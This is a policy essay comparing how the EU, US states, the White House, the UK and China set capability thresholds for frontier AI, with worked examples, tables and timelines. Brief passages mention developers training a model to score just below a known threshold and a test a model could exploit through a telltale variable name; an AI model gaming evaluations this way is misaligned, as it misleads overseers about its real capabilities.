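President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it requires several agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, but developers don't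 make the decision.

The steps that follow the decision are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, these partners are meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore precede this early, limited release, which may come some time before the public one.

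The order supplies the "if" of the if-then form but almost none of the "then". It requires no particular safeguard for a model over the threshold, and a developer may release the model whatever the government finds. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws in systems that a model might attack, but it does not specify what the developer should do about the model itself.

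The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the arrangement could leave gaps if large developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also mentions that the same administration acted more forcefully when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

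The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet a classified threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. A developer can submit a model to find out, but by then it has already built most of it. It cannot work out how far its current model is from the threshold or set an internal warning level just below it. The government can start preparing when the NSA sets the threshold, but the developer may have no time to prepare.

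Some of this uncertainty would shrink as developers submitted more models. Suppose the NSA had told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol fell below the threshold and Astra above it (neither answer is public). Sol solved 34 of Irregular's security challenges and Astra solved 86. If the NSA's tests ranked models in roughly the same way as those challenges, OpenAI could guess that the threshold lay somewhere between the two scores. It still would not know whether a model that solved 50 would fall above or below the threshold, and a developer submitting its first model would not have even this range to guide it.

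Secrecy has advantages too. Published tests could reveal which attacks the government finds hardest to stop, and a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold. But officials could describe the threshold while keeping the tests classified. OpenAI already does something like this with its definitions of High and Critical.

The voluntary framework is also secret, although the order did not require it to be. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had finalised the framework by the beginning of August but had not published it. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell what the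 reviewers were looking for or whether they were satisfied.

Ropes & Gray suggests that a voluntary scheme with enough members can become a standard that everyone has to meet. If that happened here, companies would face pressure to comply with a definition that most people could not read.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that calls for four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

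The first layer names several dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways, but it doesn't specify the level of ability at which any of them calls for stronger protection. The accord addresses repairs more directly, requiring both the internal team and the board committee to see that the company fixes any problems they identify. But it sets no standard for judging a repair. An internal team could close a problem once the known way of exploiting it stopped working, and the board could accept this.

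The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord says legislation might eventually make sense, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord names some of the harms but otherwise leaves all seven decisions to the industry.

### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has a government evaluator, the AI Security Institute, but no statute on frontier models for it to enforce. Government guidance from 2023 leaves developers to set their own thresholds. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter praised the institute for recruiting leading technical staff, so it may be better able than many regulators to judge a model. But it still depends on developers for access, and Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let it test the model Mythos 5.1 before release.

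China has set passing scores for generative AI, mainly for unlawful or harmful content, including political content. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, calls for at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers to be acceptable and requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. These scores would not measure how much a model could help someone make a pathogen.

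### The instruments compared

The table sets out who makes each decision under the EU and American instruments.

| Instrument | Scope | Capability threshold | Safeguard | Remediation standard | Sanction or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Public authorities: models above 10²⁵ operations, plus any the Commission adds | Developer sets measurable tiers and justifies them | Developer chooses; for security, it must match a list of measures or use equivalents | Developer repeats its own risk assessment; AI Office can request more | AI Office evaluations and corrective measures; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
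| California SB 53 | Legislature: models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Developer | Developer | Developer's own plan for responding to incidents | Up to $1 million per violation, including breach of its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature: same figures as California | Developer | Developer | Developer's own plan for responding to incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement |
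| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature: the most powerful models | Developer, through its framework | Developer, through its framework | Auditors check compliance | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models that developers volunteer | NSA director; classified, cyber only | None required | None | None |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Signatories | Signatories, through four layers of control | Company staff and board oversee repairs; no test given | None; outside audit by agreement |

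Public authorities set the scope of every instrument that legally binds developers, but they set a capability threshold only in the executive order, which attaches no safeguard or penalty to it. The laws with penalties use capability thresholds that developers set. None of the six instruments combines a capability threshold set by a public authority with a required safeguard and a penalty for omitting that safeguard.

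As a result, California's law can require different safeguards for identical models. Suppose a second company trains a model identical to Larch but sets a tenfold threshold in its framework. Both companies run the same trial, and the result falls between their two thresholds. Larch's developer has to install a filter, while the other company can release its model without one. Both have complied with the law, but Larch's developer would risk a fine if it also released its model without a filter. In the EU, the AI Office could at least ask the second company to justify its threshold and could request stronger safeguards.

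Governments may have begun with scope because it is easier to check. A regulator can inspect accounts and training records without knowing any biology, but a capability threshold requires it to judge what novices can already do and which test would detect a change. The need for this expertise helps explain why the only American agency with its own capability threshold is the NSA, which has long experience of cyber operations. It is a weaker explanation for the gap in remediation standards, because a legislature could require independent testers to attack a repaired safeguard before the developer restores access, without specifying the attacks in advance.

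### Proposals that could change this

Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would make more of these duties compulsory. Tam lists independent audits, incident reporting, evaluations before release and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none of the proposals had become law when he wrote in autumn 2026. The Congressional Research Service names the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would cover transparency, assessment frameworks and security testing. These proposals could still leave thresholds to developers, because a duty to evaluate does not itself determine who sets the standard for passing.

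Congress could set the thresholds that the states have left to developers, or remove the states' requirements and leave only voluntary ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard for AI, according to Ropes & Gray, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, Martino Lena reported in November 2026. The teams would see more of a model's development than the AI Office can learn from a report, but they would still be checking the model against the developer's own tiers unless the EU also changed who sets the tiers.

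## Who has the better claim to set the thresholds?

People who want developers to set capability thresholds mostly argue that developers know more and can act faster. Those who prefer regulators argue that developers have a stake in where the thresholds are set, and that the public should decide which risks it runs. The two sides are often talking about different decisions among the seven, so it helps to ask which decisions each argument applies to.

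### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the attackers

A developer's staff can study a model while it is still in training, test versions that don't refuse questions, and see what customers do with it. They can also find faults that outsiders would miss in a test, such as the telltale variable name in one of OpenAI's tests. These advantages are a good reason to give developers a large part in designing the tests, and some reason to let them choose which capability stands for a risk.

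A developer, though, has only some of the information it needs to make that choice. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about would-be attackers and society's weak points. Larch's threefold threshold, for instance, rested on a guess that fifty people a year want to mount an attack. Biologists and engineers at an AI company have no special insight into whether the number is fifty or five hundred. An intelligence agency may not know either, but it has more evidence for an estimate.

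Knowing more about a risk also doesn't give anyone the right to accept it for other people. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does, but the patient still decides whether to have it. The comparison is weaker because the patient depends on the surgeon's account of the danger, much as a regulator would depend on the developer's. But patients deal with that by getting a second opinion rather than letting the surgeon decide for them.

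### Speed

A developer can rewrite its framework as soon as its leaders agree, while a legislature usually needs months or years to amend a law. Anthropic has issued several versions of its policy in 2026 alone.

American officials were also fairly quick that year. On 29 July, eight weeks after the executive order, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the definition of a frontier model among the open questions. Five days later, a White House official said the framework was complete, according to the CNN report *White House to meet with top AI companies* (Gold, 2026). The officials took about two months, which is not much longer than a developer takes. Not having to consult the public or publish the result probably helped, so they may have gained speed at the expense of the openness people expect from a regulator.

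Developers don't always revise their frameworks as quickly as they could. OpenAI released Astra while still rewriting the framework that was supposed to govern it. A quick revision can also be a bad one, as Zhu's count of weakened commitments suggests.

Speed matters most for tests, which go out of date as models improve, and for the procedure for revising them. It matters little for deciding how much risk is tolerable, because people's views on an acceptable chance of a mass-casualty attack don't change with each model release.

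### Who gains and who bears the harm

Suppose a lenient threshold lets Larch's developer skip an expensive filter and earn an extra $200 million, but the release adds $500 million of expected harm, nearly all of it to strangers. If lawsuits would make the developer pay $50 million of that, it comes out $150 million ahead and everyone else $450 million behind. Managers who aren't callous could still prefer the lenient threshold if they read an ambiguous trial a little hopefully.

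Economists call the unpaid $450 million an externality, and Koessler and colleagues base much of their case for regulators on externalities. They argue that a regulator has better incentives than a company when the company's activity can harm outsiders. Schuett and colleagues asked experts for opinions on 98 statements about thresholds, and the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them drew the second-highest agreement.

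Developers can reply that they have reasons to be careful. A catastrophe could destroy the company that caused it, and OpenAI did rate Astra as Critical when it could have argued otherwise. They can also reply that officials are not neutral. Officials may take the blame for an attack but seldom for a vaccine delayed by a filter that blocked researchers, which gives them a reason to set thresholds too strictly. A government that wants its own companies to lead the world, or wants to use their models for its own hacking, may prefer thresholds that are too lenient. So I would not call a regulator disinterested, but it does not earn money from each release.

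Competition makes this conflict worse, as Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause showed. It also makes existing models a less reliable baseline. Suppose several companies take turns releasing models, each of which raises a novice's chance of success by a fifth over the best model already available. After seven releases, the chance is about 3.6 times what it was at the start, which is past Larch's threshold, although no single release raised it by more than a fifth. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of proposals from the University of California, Berkeley, warn against using existing models as the baseline for this reason. They worry most about models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall them.

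Some heads of AI companies now ask for outside rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. But a rule relieves competitive pressure only among the companies it covers. Governments compete too, and one that fears falling behind may relax its thresholds for much the same reason a company would.

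Regulators might also make thresholds easier to compare, but their record in other industries is discouraging. Koessler and colleagues cite a review of official limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British authority accepts a yearly chance of one in a million when companies transport dangerous substances, while a Swiss authority accepts one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels, a limit 100,000 times stricter. The two limits can be compared because both authorities published a number in the same unit. Developers could do the same without waiting for a regulator, so comparability is a stronger reason to adopt a common measure than to prefer either developers or regulators.

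### How much risk people should have to bear

Whether Larch's benefits to medicine justify a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a terrible attack depends on how much weight people give to lives, scientific benefits and uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies already answer such questions implicitly whenever they release a model. They conclude that regulators are the most legitimate source of risk thresholds, and mention that regulators in other industries have consulted the public when setting theirs.

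Raman and colleagues add that tolerance for harm varies between countries and institutions. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could repair might be a catastrophe in a poor one. They would have regulators state how severe a harm society will accept and require developers to show that their models stay within it. Outside researchers and civil society groups would assess slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination.

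This argument is strong for the first two decisions, about which harms count and how much risk is tolerable. It is much weaker for the choice of a laboratory test, which most voters have no opinion about.

The regulator's claim also depends on how it sets the thresholds. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026, Semafor) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. Officials who choose a limit in secret have legal authority, but the public cannot tell what risk they accepted on its behalf or vote them out for it. People abroad have no vote even if the limit is public, yet an American limit for Larch would decide how much risk people in Kenya or Peru run from it, even if their governments would have chosen differently.

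### Staff, access and capture

A regulator that sets a risk threshold has to check whether developers respect it. Koessler and colleagues accept that this takes a lot of effort and expertise, because someone must review each company's risk estimate case by case. Since a company has a motive to estimate low, the regulator may need to make its own estimate.

The American government did not look ready for that in August 2026. CNN reported that the White House had not named a person or organisation to lead its dealings with the developers, and that nobody outside the administration knew which part of it would run the reviews. The national cyber director, Treasury secretary and commerce secretary had all helped lead the effort.

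Skilled evaluators also need access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the best-resourced government evaluators in the world. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a Politico report, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic seems to have done so for Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to a group of American organisations. But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still sees some of the most capable models before release, including Astra.

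The institute lacked access here because of politics, so more staff would not have helped. Legal power might have helped only a little. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, but that is no threat to a company that isn't yet selling it there.

These weaknesses count against having regulators design tests and judge results, but much less against having them set the level of tolerable risk, which they can do without running the model.

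An understaffed regulator must also get its knowledge from the companies it regulates. CNN's sources said major AI companies worked closely with the White House to draft both the executive order and the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Critics call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or the largest firms in it.

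Regulatory capture could push thresholds in either direction. Large developers might persuade officials to set thresholds so high that no current product reaches them, or they might welcome strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Helping to draft a rule doesn't prove either kind of capture, since officials have to consult someone who understands the models. To detect capture, outsiders would need to compare the companies' requests with the criteria, which are secret.

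### The case for self-policing

AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. His charge gives the Trump administration a more serious reason to prefer self-policing than a dislike of rules. If the biggest developers will end up writing any binding threshold, a government might do better to keep thresholds voluntary, because a bad voluntary threshold harms fewer competitors and is easier to drop.

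But under self-policing, the same companies set the thresholds. A captured regulator might face a court, a new administration or an angry legislature, while a developer that sets its own threshold too high faces only its board and its critics. Sacks's worry is a better argument for letting small developers and outside experts see and contest a draft than for self-policing.

The administration has not consistently relied on self-policing. CNN reported that officials had stepped in to prevent or delay releases of advanced models on safety grounds in the months before the framework was ready. Developers then have the drawbacks of both systems, because they write their own thresholds and officials may still hold them to an unwritten one.

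### Public limits and private thresholds

In June 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed a way to use the strengths of both sides. It has three steps:

1. Someone sets a risk threshold, such as the one-in-10,000 limit for Larch. Ideally a regulator does this, but companies should do it if no regulator has.
2. The developer works out how an ability could lead to harm, and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. This helps it choose a capability threshold and the safeguards that go with it.
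3. When a model is ready, the developer decides mainly by testing it against the capability threshold.

They want the risk threshold to inform these decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, and no one has a good understanding of why the systems fail. A developer might therefore keep a capability threshold that seems to allow more risk than the risk threshold does, either because it distrusts the estimate or because the capability is very useful.

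That flexibility reflects the uncertainty, but it causes difficulties if the estimates never get much better. Suppose a regulator adopts the one-in-10,000 limit, and Larch's developer would rather have a tenfold threshold than a threefold one. Without asking the regulator, it can lower its guess about the number of would-be attackers from fifty to eleven. Each attacker's chance of success could then rise from one in a million to ten in a million, and the total added risk would be 99 in a million, just inside the limit. Nobody could prove that eleven was wrong, so the developer would get the threshold it wanted without any change to the regulator's limit.

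Koessler and colleagues foresaw that companies might skew their estimates. One remedy they propose is to split an attack into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and ask separate assessors about each. This makes it harder for one optimistic assessor to skew the whole result, but the result can still be inaccurate. If five assessors each make an honest error of a factor of two in the same direction, and the developer multiplies their answers, the product is wrong by a factor of 32.

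The argument that a regulator should choose the limit doesn't depend on good estimates, but poor estimates weaken the limit's practical effect. If the regulator controls only this first step, the developer's guesses largely determine the capability threshold. The regulator could regain some control by also setting the most important estimates, starting with the number of attackers, about which it has better information than the developer. Or it could set the capability threshold directly and admit that no calculation produced it. The executive order takes this second approach for hacking.

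Raman and colleagues respond to bad estimates by asking for "good, not perfect" thresholds, set well before the point of severe danger. If the range of uncertainty around a trial result overlaps the threshold, they recommend a larger trial. Under that rule, Larch's result would require one. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because users can remove the safeguards.

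A cautious threshold would put filters on some models that were never dangerous, and its wording can still be vague. Raman and colleagues set their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at a model "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals, and they define "substantial" as more than detectable. Two careful evaluators could easily disagree about that, just as they could about the "meaningful" help in OpenAI's framework. Raman and colleagues have no product to sell, so self-interest can't be the only reason thresholds are vague, and a regulator would have the same difficulty writing precise ones.

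### What experts preferred in 2024

The most direct evidence of expert opinion is a survey that Schuett and colleagues ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024 and published in August 2025. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and 166 took part. Between 126 and 128 answered the questions on who should set thresholds, rating each option from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

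| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

The respondents did not want companies to decide alone, even temporarily, but they did want companies to give input, an idea that scored +1.12. They evidently saw the companies' knowledge as a reason to consult them, not to put them in charge. Input from academic institutions scored higher, at +1.43, and input from the general public lower, at +0.66. Some respondents doubted that the public knows enough to contribute much.

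The result for governments and companies together is harder to interpret, because a mean near zero could reflect either indifference or a split among the experts. The question gave the example of governments setting outer bounds while companies set individual thresholds, which is close to what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had proposed a few months earlier. The experts as a group therefore neither clearly supported nor clearly opposed this arrangement.

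Panels did best, but they were also the easiest option to like. Academia, the public sector, companies and civil society each supplied between a fifth and about a quarter of the respondents, and only the panel included all four. The question didn't specify who would decide if the panel disagreed. It also covered all thresholds together, so respondents couldn't choose the public to set the tolerable risk and engineers to choose the test. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, not authoritative. The answers also predate the laws and incidents of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed some minds.

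Another survey supports the same conclusion. Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Uuk and others in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. A third party need not be a regulator, so this is better evidence against developers setting the thresholds than for governments doing so.

### Whether a fixed standard is the right aim

Some people think both sides are arguing over the wrong thing. The American Enterprise Institute's objection to detailed rules is one version of this view, and a few experts in the 2024 survey doubted whether thresholds suit AI at all. Schuett and colleagues admit that they never asked about this directly and their questions may have made thresholds seem desirable.

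There are good reasons for the doubt, because once a score decides whether a company may release a model, the company has a motive to train for the score, which then becomes a worse measure of the danger. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Respondents largely agreed that it could affect thresholds. A test written into law would be an easy target, and regulators would be slow to replace it.

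The objection that a fixed test goes out of date doesn't apply to a fixed limit on risk. A limit of one in 10,000 on the yearly chance of an attack still holds when a new model appears, and it leaves developers free to find cheaper or better ways to stay under it. Koessler and colleagues count this among the advantages of risk thresholds. But developers can skew their risk estimates to stay under a limit, just as they can train a model to get the score they want on a test.

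Another option is for developers to argue, with evidence, that each model is safe, in a document called a safety case. The regulator judges the argument as a whole. Raman and colleagues favour this approach, and it suits a field where no single test captures the danger. A safety case doesn't remove the need for a standard, because the regulator still has to decide how convincing an argument must be. Unless the regulator states that in advance, developers can't know what to prepare, and nobody can check whether it treated two companies alike.

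### Where the arguments conflict

| Decision | Best reason for developers | Best reason for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | They may notice a new danger first | The people at risk should have a say |
| How much risk is tolerable | They know the benefits they would give up | The choice is a public one |
| Which capability stands for the risk | They know the model | They know more about attackers, and can set one baseline for competitors |
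| Which test detects it | They know the model and can update tests quickly | A common test makes results comparable |
| Which safeguard it calls for | They know what they can build | Other people bear the cost of a weak safeguard |
| What shows that a fix works | They can inspect the safeguard from inside | They don't profit from a pass |
| Who may revise the answers | They can act within weeks | They don't profit from a weaker threshold |

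On the second and fourth decisions, the two sides' arguments mostly address different questions, so someone could accept both. Developers' skill at testing gives them no special claim to decide how much danger other people should accept, and a regulator's public mandate doesn't help it write test questions about virology.

Regulators' and developers' claims conflict over which capability should stand for the risk. Choosing that capability turns a public limit into something engineers can test, so it requires both the regulator's authority and the developer's knowledge. The example of the eleven attackers shows how much the outcome depends on who makes this choice. Regulators probably have the better claim to set the assumptions about people, and developers the assumptions about the model, but a threshold requires both.

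Two of the arguments for regulators, public consent and comparable thresholds, also conflict with each other. If each country's public chooses its own limit, the limits will differ, and a developer that sells worldwide will face thresholds that are legitimate but hard to compare. A single international limit would remove those differences, but it would overrule some of the publics whose consent justified having regulators choose.

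Both sides also have a strong case about who should control revisions. If Larch's developer discovers that its trial was badly designed, everyone gains from letting it replace the trial that week. But the same freedom would let it raise a threshold from threefold to tenfold and release a model that the old threshold would have held back. A rule could allow developers to replace a flawed trial but require permission to change a threshold. However, a developer can also effectively raise a threshold by switching to a harder laboratory procedure that fewer novices complete with Larch's help, and describe this as an improvement to the test. Someone outside the company would have to understand the test well enough to notice.

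## What is lost when an outside definition comes late?

Even a regulator with the best claim to set a threshold could set it after a model has passed it. Safeguards take time to build. A filter needs examples of the requests it should block, engineers to train it and testers to attack it, and protecting a model's weights may mean rebuilding the computer systems that hold them. A government evaluator has to hire specialists and design tests before it can check these safeguards.

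Much of that work depends on details in the definition. Without knowing whether the threshold will concern novices or trained biologists, Larch's developer can't tell which questions the filter should block, and an agency can't tell whom to recruit for a trial.

### Lead time, preparation time and slack

Lead time, from the definition to the first model that meets it, has to cover preparation time, which is how long the safeguards, tests and staff take once people know what to prepare for. The difference is the slack:

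slack = lead time − preparation time

Positive slack means the protections are ready before the model. If the slack is negative, the developer must hold the model back, release it without adequate protection, or improvise.

Lead time depends on how fast models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In 2026 it estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months, and cautioned that the newest models had exceeded that trend.

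Suppose the best current model can complete four-hour tasks and the capability threshold is 32 hours, three doublings away. At 4.7 months per doubling, the first model crosses the threshold after 14.1 months. If preparation takes six months, the developer and the evaluator need the definition by month 8.1. A regulator that takes 24 months to write the rule finishes 9.9 months after the crossing. Preparation then lasts until month 30, so the safeguards are ready 15.9 months after the crossing. By then, at the same rate, models could complete tasks more than ten times as long as they could at the crossing.

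With eight-month doublings, the crossing comes at month 24, just as the regulator publishes its rule. Preparation has yet to start at that point, so the slack is minus six months.

| Time taken to write the rule | Slack with 4.7-month doublings | Slack with 8-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | +6.1 months | +16 months |
| 9 months | −0.9 months | +9 months |
| 24 months | −15.9 months | −6 months |

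Each of these rule-writing times matches a real case. The June 2026 executive order, as published in the Federal Register, gave American officials 60 days to set a threshold and design a framework around it. California's SB 53 took almost nine months from its introduction in January 2025 to the governor's signature. The European Commission gave standards bodies about 23 months to write technical standards for the AI Act, and they missed the deadline. The Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

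The calculation is very sensitive to the rate of improvement. If the newest models are a better guide than the trend and the true doubling time is three months, models cross the threshold at month nine and the definition is due by month three. The threshold must also be in the same unit as the trend. Larch's threshold concerns a novice's chance of success in a laboratory, so a trend in the length of hacking tasks can't be used to estimate when models will reach it.

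Developers can also start some of the work without a rule. Better security for a model's weights, for instance, is useful under almost any wording of the definition. If four of the six months of preparation are work of this kind, only two months of work have to wait for the definition, which is then due by month 12.1. The 24-month rule would still come 11.9 months too late.

### The United States after Mythos

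In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the company delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 organisations important to cyber defence, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic made this decision before the government had set any threshold for hacking ability.

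The White House had been considering pre-release checks on AI models since at least the spring, and Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made them compulsory. In May, President Trump rejected a later draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while the order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

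David Sacks, the White House adviser, welcomed the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 because developers could now take part "without delaying new model releases". That reason doesn't address whether reviewers can do their work in 30 days. The government uses the review period to prepare, so the cut will leave it less prepared unless reviewers had more time than they needed.

The officials' framework is dated 31 July, a day before their own 60-day deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

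The framework was late relative to the models. Mythos Preview probably meets the classified threshold, since it helped prompt the order. If it does, the definition came three to four months after the first model to meet it. A week after the date on the framework, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, and it released the model four weeks later. Even if no earlier model had met the threshold, the framework would have come at most five weeks before Astra's release.

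The delay probably did less damage than these dates suggest. The framework mainly calls for developers to provide access, which shouldn't take six months to arrange, and Anthropic had already begun sharing what Mythos Preview found. Defenders outside Anthropic's group of partners had more to lose from the delay. The order gave the Treasury 30 days, until early July, to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which the order singles out for help, could have used one in April.

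#### A finished text that outsiders cannot read

Developers can't start preparing to meet a definition until they can read it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the text in August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages of records. In the post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026), a well-known critic of the AI industry, judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

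The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers sharing models with other governments.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that the government would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. One of the exemptions the government cited for the framework covers classified information, but Constantin had reported in August that the framework, unlike the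 thresholds, was not classified.

The secrecy affects some developers more than others. The three companies that reviewed a draft could start preparing, at least for the procedure, in July or earlier. Open-source developers, whom Stan describes as largely left out, had no such head start, yet the NSA could classify one of their models as a covered frontier model. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense, points out that developers can't avoid the label by declining to take part in the programme.

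#### Officials without a rule or a staff

Officials may also act without any definition. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an opinion piece from a libertarian think tank, says that the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company earlier in the year with little justification, and that Emil Michael, vice-chair of the president's AI task force, has said the government would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". The piece criticises the lack of a threshold for when a company has failed to keep its commitments. Cato is usually wary of regulation, so its complaint is good evidence that a missing definition can be a burden on developers as well as a danger to the public. Companies can't prepare for an official's judgement of whether they have cooperated the way they can prepare to comply with a strict rule.

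The government's preparation was also behind. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre's director was fired within days of being hired in April, the month Anthropic previewed Mythos. His replacement left after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting director since. An earlier threshold would have given Congress a specific task to fund, though it would not have fixed these problems by itself.

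The timetable for the White House Accord has a different problem, because an auditor could start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The second deadline comes about four months after the companies signed. At the AI Security Institute's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow by about 80% in that time.

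### Europe's late code and later standards

The EU set the dates for developers' duties under the AI Act, then fell behind on the documents that explain how to meet them. The Act took effect on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Act called for the code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, which would have left developers three months to adapt. The Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

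Three weeks is not long enough to design measurable tiers for four kinds of risk, but in practice developers had more time. They had seen several drafts, and the Commission's power to enforce these duties began only in August 2026. A developer that started when the final code appeared had almost 13 months before it could face a fine. Delaying enforcement gives companies time to prepare without leaving them in doubt about the rule.

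The technical standards were a more serious failure. They concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Capability thresholds cover frontier models instead, but the delay shows what happens when a law relies on definitions that someone else has yet to write. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on matters such as accuracy and human oversight by 30 April 2025. They missed that date, and the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

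In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties. The resulting law, known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date. It delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Postponement works for companies because they get more time between the standard and the duty, and none of them has to comply with a standard that doesn't exist. But the hiring software is already in use, so people who apply for jobs through it go without the law's protection for another 16 months. Postponing a duty on frontier models would have the same weakness, because a model could become able to help a novice make a pathogen before the duty takes effect.

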